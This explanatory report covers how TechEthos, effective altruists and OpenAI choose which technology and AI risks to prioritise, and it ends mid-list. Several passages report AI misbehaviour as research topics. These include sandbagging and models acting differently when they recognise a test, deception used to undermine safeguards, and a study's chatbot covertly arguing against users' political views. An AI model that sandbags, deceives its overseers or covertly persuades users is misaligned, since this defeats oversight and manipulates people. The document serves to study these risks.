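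TechEthos won the grant and selected its technologies between January and October 2021. Buchinger, Kienegger and colleagues (2022) say in *Reviewing the Horizon Scan* that the team reviewed more than 100 documents by governments, research organisations, think tanks and businesses. The team found about 150 technologies, grouped them into 35 families, and narrowed these to 16, then five, then three. TechEthos' *Description of selected high socio-economic impact technologies* (2021) lists nine criteria across five dimensions of impact.

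| Dimension | What gave a technology a high score |
|---|---|
| Industrial and economic | Radical novelty, uses in many sectors, strong interest from industry and investors |
| Ethical | Large effects on ethical principles, and a need for new guidance |
| Public | Large effects on societal challenges and on people's lives |
| Policy | A prominent place in government strategies and foresight exercises |
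| Legal | A need for significant changes in the law |

Most of these criteria measure pervasiveness. None isolates severity, and since "impact" includes benefits, a technology that cured a common disease could score as high as one that caused it. A technology scored higher on the policy criterion if governments were already working on it, but lower on the ethics criterion if someone had already written guidance. AI in 2021 would have done very well on policy and less well on ethics, so whether it was selected depended on which criterion the team used to screen technologies.

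### Why TechEthos left out AI

*Ethical and social impacts-driven horizon scanning of new and emerging technologies* (Porcari, Buceti and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for excluding each of the 19 technology families that did not reach the list of 16. The paper's reason for excluding AI is that existing guidance partly covered its ethics. It cites guidelines from SIENNA and from SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI that also ran a Delphi study. Specific uses of AI went into other families.

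Existing guidance is among the reasons for nine of the 19 exclusions. The team excluded molecular engineering because it saw little ethical impact there, and military technology because the EU programme funded only civil research. AI is therefore on the same list as molecular engineering, even though the team left AI out because several projects had already found its ethics important enough to study.

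In risk triage terms, this was a novelty requirement, and the team applied it unevenly. Partial coverage was enough to exclude AI. But neurotechnologies reached the final three even though some project members pointed out that other projects had covered brain-computer interfaces well and that SIENNA had dealt with many of the issues in its work on human enhancement.

The survey that followed is another reason to doubt the gate. In May and June 2021 the partners invited about 300 experts to rate the 16 remaining families, and 77 from 21 countries replied. AI was no longer on the list, so nobody rated it, but 42 people rated the need for ethical guidance on "cognitive technologies", a family that included chatbots, smart assistants and language processing. Twenty-two rated the need very high, 16 high and four medium, and nobody rated it lower. Only neurotechnologies had a larger share of "very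 high" answers. *TechEthos technology portfolio* (Buchinger, Kinegger and colleagues, 2022) gives the full counts.

Experts saw a great need for guidance on a family made up largely of AI techniques, soon after the team had set AI aside because existing guidelines partly covered it. These judgments don't quite contradict each other, since the family also included technologies for influencing behaviour, and the respondents may not have known SIENNA's work. Still, excluding an option before anyone scores it should require better evidence than the existence of some guidelines.

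### Triage by three filters

The survey did not separate the families very well. On each question, most of them had a median answer of "high". The project's advisory board suggested what it called "triage", and the team turned this into three filters:

1. The need for ethical guidance had to be at least high. A family with a very high need went through whatever its other scores.
2. Interest from industry and investors had to be at least high.
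3. The impact on people's lives had to be very high.

The team set the last threshold at "very high" because "high" would have left too many families to discuss in a one-day workshop. It considered even eight too many. The five that passed were environmental and climate technologies, data processing, cognitive technologies, neurotechnologies and mobility. Porcari and colleagues give the third criterion as impact on societal challenges, but only the climate family had a very high median on that question, so the criterion that produced these five must be impact on people's lives.

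Some results depended on a single person's rating. Of the 21 people who rated the need for guidance on climate technologies, ten chose medium or low and 11 chose high or very high. If one person had answered "medium" instead of "high", the median would have dropped to medium and the family would have failed the first filter. Autonomous systems, which included self-driving vehicles and industrial robots, missed the third filter by one rating. Nine of 19 people called their impact on people's lives very high, and a tenth would have been enough. Buchinger and colleagues checked the survey against patents and other data and might have corrected for this, but the filter results alone are not enough to conclude that one family mattered more than the other.

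### How language processing came back

On 2 July 2021, 28 people met online to discuss the five families. They considered the European Commission's priorities, what TechEthos could add, what interested the researchers, and how soon the technologies would reach the market. The team then chose climate engineering, digital extended reality and neurotechnologies, which it presented as interacting with the planet, the digital world and the human body.

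This choice aimed for a varied set rather than the three highest scores. Virtual and augmented reality had failed the third filter, yet they became the core of "digital extended reality", a new family that also included chatbots, virtual companions, emotion recognition and natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. AI therefore returned, but only in some of its uses. Buchinger and colleagues mostly list near-term harms for it, such as profiling, manipulation, surveillance and discrimination. The only item on their list close to alignment is "human supervision/control".

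Porcari and colleagues say that the project preferred technologies with short- to medium-term impacts because they were better documented and more widely known, which made the assessment more reliable. This uses imminence as a proxy for good evidence. The two often go together, but not always. EPA's ecologists had strong grounds for worrying about global warming, which was slow, and a company can release a product next month that nobody outside it has studied. The preference was also not strict. TechEthos expected neurotechnologies to take a medium to long time to reach a mass market, and workshop participants urged the project to look more than five years ahead. Porcari and colleagues accept that searching for early signs of long-term trends would have complemented their work.

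### Case studies are not forecasts

TechEthos was looking for case studies from which to develop ethics guidelines, and its team thought almost any selection from its list of 16 "high socio-economic impact" technology families would have made an interesting project. The absence of AI from the list would be absurd in a forecast, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months before TechEthos ended. But the project had about €4 million and an instruction to complement SIENNA, so another general study of AI ethics would have been hard to justify, and including language processing turned out to be a very good choice.

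The judgement that existing guidance covered AI went out of date. SIENNA and SHERPA had written their guidelines before general-purpose chatbots reached the public, and EU lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose AI models that were missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The severity of most risks changes slowly, but guidance can stop covering a technology within a year if the technology changes. A funder who excludes a problem because others have dealt with it should therefore set a date to check whether their work still covers it.

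This defence applies less to ETICA, because Stahl presents its ranking as a basis for prioritising "activities and policies". The project did acknowledge its limits, though. CORDIS warns that the team may have missed the most important technologies, but argues that even an uncertain picture of the future is better than waiting for problems to happen.

### Brey's method and SIENNA's seven steps

To analyse the three technologies it had chosen, TechEthos started from anticipatory technology ethics, which the philosopher Philip Brey proposed in 2012, partly in response to ETICA. *From speculation to reality* (Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the three levels the analyst looks at: the technology in general, the artefacts and procedures that people make with it, and the applications of these in particular settings. With nuclear technology, for example, reactors and weapons belong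 to the second level, and a particular use of either belongs to the third.

Engineers are the main source of knowledge about the first level, while forecasts and expert surveys help with the other two. The analyst then compares the descriptions with a list of ethical principles and values to identify possible issues. In the evaluation stage, the analyst asks how likely each issue is to arise and where values conflict. In an optional last stage, the analyst assigns responsibility for dealing with the issues.

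The levels help explain how TechEthos treated AI. The team excluded AI as a technology, for which general guidelines existed, but readmitted some of its applications, for which those guidelines were less useful. A funder can reach different conclusions about the novelty of the same field depending on the level it assesses.

SIENNA's researchers developed Brey's approach further. Brey, King and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, divide the work into seven steps:

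1. Specify the subject, aim and scope.
2. Separate the levels of the subject.
3. Describe it, including how it may develop.
4. Identify its likely impacts and the people with a stake in it.
5. Identify possible ethical issues.
6. Analyse them.
7. Evaluate them and recommend what to do, if the user wants this.

A funder can't use either method to decide which technology to study first. In SIENNA's version, the user chooses the subject in step 1, and the evaluation in step 7 is optional. Brey's evaluation stage goes a little further, since it can show that one issue with chatbots is more likely than another, but it has no weights and no common scale for comparing chatbots with solar geoengineering. Both methods are for studying a technology thoroughly after somebody has picked it, so it would be unfair to expect a ranking from them.

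Umbrello and colleagues moved the approach further from ranking. After using it in TechEthos, they recommended putting uncertainty before likelihood so that analysts would explore a wider range of values and conflicts. They also wanted to involve more of the public and to consider benefits as well as harms. An analyst who follows this advice is less likely to discard a problem such as loss of control early because it seems improbable. But a funder dividing a budget between loss of control and fraud still needs some estimate of how likely each one is.

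## How do effective altruists compare problems?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and AI misalignment, mostly by three criteria: importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's online forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which published *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, uses the formula to advise people on what to work on.

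### The formula

The formula multiplies three fractions, which measure importance, tractability and neglectedness in that order:

(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good that one extra dollar does. The formula works equally well for an extra year of someone's work.

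Neglectedness matters because an extra dollar is a bigger share of a small budget. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the world's annual spending at over $80 billion on cancer research and $800 million on tuberculosis research. An extra $1 million raises the tuberculosis budget by 0.125 per cent and the cancer budget by about 0.001 per cent. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis, but this offsets only part of the hundredfold difference in funding.

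The formula defines tractability unusually, as the share of the problem that people would solve if they increased the resources by a given percentage, typically by doubling them. Doubling might take $10 million for a small field and $10 billion for a large one.

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between alignment and AI-assisted fraud (the numbers here are made up). Solving alignment would remove a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die early and lose 40 healthy years each, so it would save 3.2 billion healthy years on average. Solving AI-assisted fraud would spare its victims the equivalent of 10 million healthy years. Doubling the resources spent on each problem would solve 1 per cent of alignment or 10 per cent of fraud.

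| | Alignment | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained per 1% of the problem solved | 32 million | 100,000 |
| Share solved per 1% increase in resources | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Current yearly spending | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Healthy years gained from an extra $1 million | 160,000 | 1,000 |

Alignment comes out 160 times better than fraud as a use of the donor's $1 million. Fraud is ten times more tractable, but the alignment problem is 320 times bigger, and $1 million is a five times larger share of alignment's budget than of fraud's (320 × 5 ÷ 10 = 160).

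80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, so people can add the three scores instead of multiplying the underlying values. Two extra points mean ten times as much good, and a factor of 160 is about 4.4 points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are at least 4 points apart, and treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

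*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* points out that very few people fill in the formula. Coefficient Giving uses the criteria as rough guides to cost-effectiveness, and over the past decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability. This change makes more sense as a judgement about evidence than as arithmetic, since the formula's units no longer cancel if one fraction counts double. Coefficient Giving found tractability hard to predict a few years ahead. Its example is the campaign for more housebuilding in American cities, which it supported early and which later won major changes in New York and California.

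Coefficient Giving works on crowded problems if they are important enough, so it does not require a problem to be neglected. It comes closer to requiring the right person to run the programme, and will hold off on entering some areas until it has that person.

### The next dollar and the whole budget

The formula's result depends on how much others already spend, so it applies only to the next unit of effort. If the donor in the example gives $1 million to alignment, the next $1 million does slightly less good. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources achieves about the same progress. On that assumption, once alignment spending reached $32 billion a year, the benefit of an extra $1 million would fall from 160,000 healthy years to 1,000, the same as for fraud.

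A small donor can ignore diminishing returns. Even a gift of $10 million would reduce the return on alignment by only about 5 per cent, so the donor should give everything to alignment if the numbers are right. A government that controlled all the spending on both problems would have to take diminishing returns into account. Its best split would be 32 to 1 in favour of alignment, not 160 to 1, because current spending drops out of the calculation and only importance and tractability remain.

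80,000 Hours recommends that a large, coordinated group work out the ideal allocation across problems and then move towards it. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good because it is uncertain which moral and factual assumptions are right.

### Why alignment comes out near the top

In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored risks from AI over a thousand times higher than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. These were the highest- and lowest-scoring of its ten most promising areas. The premises behind such results have stayed much the same since then.

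80,000 Hours compares problems from what it calls a longtermist perspective, judging a problem's importance mainly by its effects on future generations. Its scoring table gives a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours admits that such exchange rates are extremely uncertain and that the table is not fully up to date. It invites people with other values to use their own definition of importance.

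A donor can favor alignment without valuing future people, though. The example counted only people alive today and still put alignment far ahead. Counting only them, a donor would be justified in choosing alignment if solving it removed a chance of catastrophe greater than about 1 in 16,000. The more the donor values future people, the lower this threshold becomes. If the donor expects a thousand future people for every person alive now, and counts them equally, a chance of about 1 in 16 million is enough.

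Many experts think the probability of disaster is much higher than either figure. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 5 per cent for each of 24 AI risks, even if governments and companies take pragmatic measures. But a catastrophe by the study's definition is far less severe than extinction. The estimates also cover all 24 risks, so they are a stronger reason to worry about AI in general than to choose alignment.

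The last premise is that the field is small. If alignment had the $1 billion budget that fraud has in the example, its advantage would fall from 160 times to 32 times.

### How small is the field?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure is closer to the number of alignment researchers, because the second group includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on AI already in use. The technical workforce has been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 750 by the end of 2026.

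All these figures are rough. They are intuitive guesses for each organisation, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and they leave out people who work on safety only part of the time. The list gives 30 people for Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that the new data had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true current number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the count. That would put the technical field in 2025 at between 900 and 1,200 people.

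An error of this size barely affects the ranking. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, one with 1,000 scores 6, and one with 10,000 scores 4. Alignment's score therefore fell from about 7.0 to 6.4 as the technical field doubled from 300 people to 600. Each doubling lowers the score by 0.6 points, which means the next researcher does half as much good as before. If the field grew by 21 per cent a year, its score would take about 12 years to fall by two points.

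Money could change the score much faster. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research in 2025 and planned to spend $40 million on them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to one non-profit, Redwood Research, and estimates that $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

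Anthropic has now listed its shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Non-profits are preparing to expand, and alignment will have to compete with them for the money. But even if only $1 billion of Stan's $40 billion reached alignment each year, the field would score 4 or less for neglectedness. In the worked example, an extra $1 million would do a fifth as much good if alignment spending rose from $200 million to $1 billion. Alignment would still rank above fraud, but with more realistic numbers a change of that size could easily reverse a ranking.

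Funding for alignment could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the field's large donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth invested in AI. If AI shares crashed, alignment would become more neglected and its score would rise. But a commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether safety funding would also be much less valuable then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

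### Which alignment research, and who was asked

A donor who settles on alignment still has to choose a kind of research. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues covers this choice. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in the areas the survey listed, and 53 of them rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Most of those who described their background were from machine learning or computer science.

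An area counted as important if solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of an AI harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. This threshold is far below extinction, so a respondent could rate alignment research highly without thinking about the distant future.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability and left out neglectedness. This is defensible because their tractability question concerned an additional $10 million. Another $10 million should achieve less in an area that already has plenty of money, so a careful respondent would already have taken existing funding into account, and a separate neglectedness score would have counted it twice.

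They ranked 76 areas, and the list below shows some from the top, middle and bottom, with ratings out of 5 and the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
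| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 15 | Controlling models that developers do not trust | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate, in which models criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 47 | Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 75 | Why training algorithms favour some solutions over others | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
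| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical tests and monitoring ranked high, while theory about how neural networks learn ranked low. This broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact order, because deception tests would have moved from third place to first if one person had rated their tractability one point higher. Respondents largely agreed about finding hidden capabilities in models, which 16 of them rated, but were sharply divided over building provably safe AI systems.

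O'Brien and colleagues conclude that testing for dangerous capabilities still gets too little money for its importance. The ratings support more funding but include no figures on current spending. Of the 31 respondents who favoured this work, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people.

The survey also doesn't show how alignment ranks against most near-term harms. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They invited researchers fairly evenly across the categories, but few respondents chose these areas.

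### Problems that people neglect for good reasons

Neglectedness can be a warning sign, because people may have looked at the problem and decided that they couldn't solve it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes are trying to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard.

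The formula should account for this by giving a hopeless problem a very low tractability score. But spending is fairly easy to look up, while tractability is mostly guesswork, so the neglectedness score that favours the problem tends to be more reliable than the tractability score that counts against it. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

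Some problems are neglected for bad reasons. Coefficient Giving points to those that mainly affect people without money or influence. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year but used to receive only $10 million to $15 million in philanthropic funding. The problem was also tractable. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 per cent. Coefficient Giving launched a fund for lead poisoning in 2024 and spent $42 million in its first year.

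Alignment is a harder case than lead, because nobody has a proven remedy that only needs funding. The stronger argument for it is about values. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about a group ten times more than the average person does should expect to have about ten times more impact by helping that group, at least by their own standards, because others will have left good opportunities unused. If most people undervalue future generations, alignment could be neglected for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. This is a good argument for people who share those values, but others may think the low spending on future generations is about right.

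### Factors that overlap

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours' definitions give neglectedness too much weight. People who use the criteria informally can easily make a related mistake. If they ask "would another $1 million achieve much here?", their answer already accounts for how crowded the field is, so giving extra credit for neglectedness counts the same advantage twice. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this problem, and its formal definition of tractability avoids it by using a percentage increase in resources instead of a fixed amount.

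The formal definition doesn't make the factors independent. A new field may have easy discoveries left, so its tractability can fall as it grows. A field with three researchers may need a few more before anyone can make progress, so the first extra dollars may do less than later ones. 80,000 Hours thinks such increasing returns are unusual for whole problems, but the formula works best when progress follows a smooth curve. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors have instead proposed estimating the average good that each unit of work has done so far, then comparing the next unit with that average. This removes the separate neglectedness score but still requires an estimate of the next unit's effect.

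A problem's ranking also depends on how broadly it is defined. Merging problems tended to raise their position in EPA's rankings, but splitting a problem often helps under the three-factor framework. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because malaria is a particularly promising part of that field. "Detecting deception in AI models" could rank above "making AI safe" for the same reason, and supporters of fraud prevention could choose an equally promising part of their own field.

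Even the amount currently spent on alignment depends on what counts as alignment work. AI companies put a lot of work into making their products follow instructions, and some of that probably helps with alignment. 80,000 Hours would leave such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lower the tractability score instead, since others will already have tried many of the obvious ideas. This method is consistent, but an analyst who forgets to lower the tractability score will make alignment look like a much higher priority than it is.

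The same issue affects the case for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They think AI could transform society, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society will need defences that do not depend on models being aligned.

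If they are right about resilience, the neglectedness criterion, which usually favours alignment, would favour resilience more. But their essay announces a new organisation to work on these questions, and it gives no spending figure to support its claim about neglect. Banks' fraud controls, hospital emergency plans and ordinary cybersecurity all contribute to resilience, and together they cost far more than alignment research. The claim is more plausible for work that directly prepares institutions for advanced AI. A fair comparison would also need an estimate of how much an extra $1 million could achieve in that work.

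### Probabilities that nobody can measure

In the worked example, alignment ranks ahead of fraud if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and well behind it if the chance is 1 in 100,000. No one can tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. Data on past disasters don't help much, and an expert who says "very unlikely" could mean either.

Defenders of alignment can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. If they put the risk at a few per cent, it is still far above 1 in 16,000 even if that estimate is ten times too high. This is a good reply about the size of the risk, but the formula also includes how much extra research would reduce it. If doubling the resources solved 0.005 per cent of the alignment problem instead of 1 per cent, alignment would rank below fraud even with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Evidence about tractability is also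 weaker than evidence about risk.

80,000 Hours deals with this partly by assuming at first that an intervention isn't very effective, and revising that assumption only as far as the evidence justifies. It also checks the scores against other evidence and common sense. This makes its advice more sensible and its rankings less mechanical, because they then depend on how much the analysts trust speculative estimates. The analysts could still disagree about when to do the work, even if they agreed on everything else.

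### People who think alike

Agreement among the people who assign these scores is weaker evidence if they share the same background. Many alignment researchers, their funders and the careers advisers who steer people into the field belong to the same movement or read the same arguments, so their estimates of risk and tractability are not independent. Averaging those estimates reduces random error but doesn't correct a shared mistake. O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own research, because the survey was anonymous.

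Supporters can point out that the framework makes disagreements visible. A critic who thinks future people should count for less, or that doubling the field would achieve almost nothing, can change one number and see how the result changes. In 2016, 80,000 Hours offered a quiz that let readers vary the assumptions behind its scores. This is an advantage over a committee that only announces its priorities. It helps less when everyone involved has left out the same problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, for example, respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from a list of 105.

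## How do AI companies, regulators and government institutes select risks?

An AI company has to decide which dangers to test each new model for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on the worst risks from its models. A risk that fails any one of them stays off the main list, however severe it is. Under the effective altruists' formula, by contrast, a problem's great importance can make up for low tractability.

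| Gate | What it takes to pass | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from an AI capability to severe harm | Probability, but with no minimum figure |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Tractability, loosely |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | Severity |
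| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI | Novelty |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it | Irreversibility, or speed |

In the last criterion, "instantaneous" describes how fast harm occurs once something has gone wrong, not how soon anyone expects that to happen. A catastrophe expected in 2045 could therefore meet it, although the five-year horizon in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would have excluded that catastrophe.

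OpenAI's "net new" criterion also differs from the novelty criterion in TechEthos, which left out AI because existing guidance partly covered it. OpenAI asks whether someone could have done the same damage without the most advanced AI, regardless of what guidance exists.

OpenAI set the severity threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms through its other safety work. Three groups of capabilities met all five criteria and became "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable). OpenAI defines two thresholds for each category. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model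 at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too.

Putting a risk on this list can redirect a lot of money and staff time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This evidence, and a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, led OpenAI to pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

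### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had no such gates. The company looked for a minimal set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and settled on four categories. Its definition of catastrophe was also looser. It used the same threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals" without giving a number.

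| Category in 2023 | Treatment in 2025 | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked | No change to explain |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biology and chemistry still tracked; nuclear and radiological threats moved to research | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; acting alone for long periods, and self-replication, moved to research | Self-improvement is a separate risk with its own tests; the scenarios for the others are not mature enough |
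| Persuasion | Removed from the framework | It does not fit the criteria |

These changes are smaller than they look. The 2023 persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Both reappeared among the research topics in 2025, deception as a way for a model to undermine its safeguards and social engineering as something a model might do while acting alone. Persuasion of the public was the main topic that the framework dropped altogether.

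OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document from November, still assesses the new models under the three tracked categories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High threshold for self-improvement. But OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, which it plans to revise.

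### Was OpenAI right to drop persuasion?

In 2023 OpenAI set four risk levels for persuasion. A Medium-risk model was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High-risk model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical-risk model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

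OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moves persuasion to other parts of the company's work, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. OpenAI also thinks many of the problems need solutions across society, including ways to trace where content came from. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion failed to meet, but it refers readers to its definition of severe harm, so it was most likely severity.

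Persuasion would probably have met the measurability criterion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI models shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Coaching the debaters against the model that had beaten them reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

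These results put AI above Medium on the 2023 scale. Researchers can measure persuasion well, but they can't tell whether AI reaches High, because persuading one person in a private chat is different from changing a country's politics, and OpenAI never defined "change agent" precisely enough to test for one.

An experiment on everyday use found much smaller effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an interval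 from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question may be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small shift. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved a different group by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had too few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of its users. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent of the users still never came across the argument.

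This supports OpenAI's preference for watching how people use its products. A test before release would detect the 21-point effect, but not how often such conversations happen. However, the experiment covered only one policy and one kind of persuader, an assistant that waits for its user to bring up a suitable subject. A political campaign that texts voters, or a fraudster, can start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations.

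OpenAI made its decision more than a year before either study, so the studies can't explain the decision, but they can be used to test it. Neither study estimated deaths or economic damage, which points to a weakness in the severity gate. A manipulated election may cause no deaths and no economic damage that is easy to measure, so it would fail the gate however badly it damaged a democracy. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework.

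### Discrimination, job loss and loss of control

The verdicts in the next table come from applying OpenAI's published definitions to three other risks. OpenAI did not make these judgments, and several are debatable.

| Gate | Discrimination | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, for example through biased medical decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly: tests detect biased answers, but the harm depends on how people use them | Partly: tests show which tasks a model can do, but employers decide whom to replace | Weakly: models may behave differently when they recognise a test |
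| Severe | Unclear, since many smaller losses would have to add up | Probably, if lost wages count as damage | Yes |
| Net new | Probably not | Probably, given how many kinds of work AI can now do cheaply | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually neither | Probably neither | Yes |

Job loss can easily reach the severity threshold. If 10 million people each lost $30,000 a year (invented figures), they would lose $300 billion in total. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would subtract employers' savings. Job loss is less likely to meet the last criterion, because it usually spreads over months or years and governments can pay benefits or retrain people. If OpenAI dropped that criterion, there would be a good case for adding job loss to the list.

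Discrimination most clearly fails the "net new" criterion, because employers and lenders discriminated long before AI, and some were using automated screening by 2021. One could still argue for including it. If thousands of employers rely on the same model, it might reject the same applicant everywhere, which no single biased manager could do. This argument is reasonable, and OpenAI's definition does allow for differences in scale. But courts can order compensation for many of the individual harms, so it would still be hard to show that discrimination meets the last criterion.

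Loss of control does well on every criterion except measurability, where it falls short because researchers don't yet know how to test for it well. The other two risks fall short because of their own characteristics, or at least because of how OpenAI defines severe harm.

### Severe risks that nobody can measure yet

A measurability gate gives priority to risks for which good tests already exist or are within reach. This can keep researchers from learning to measure other risks, even severe ones, because developing good tests takes time and money.

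OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its list of tracked risks largely because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified, though few outcomes are worse. Another good reason was that building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. Classification makes the risk harder to study outside government, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a bomb would kill.

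OpenAI's partial answer is a second list, the "Research Categories". Besides nuclear and radiological threats, it contains four topics close to alignment:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in safety tests than in real use.
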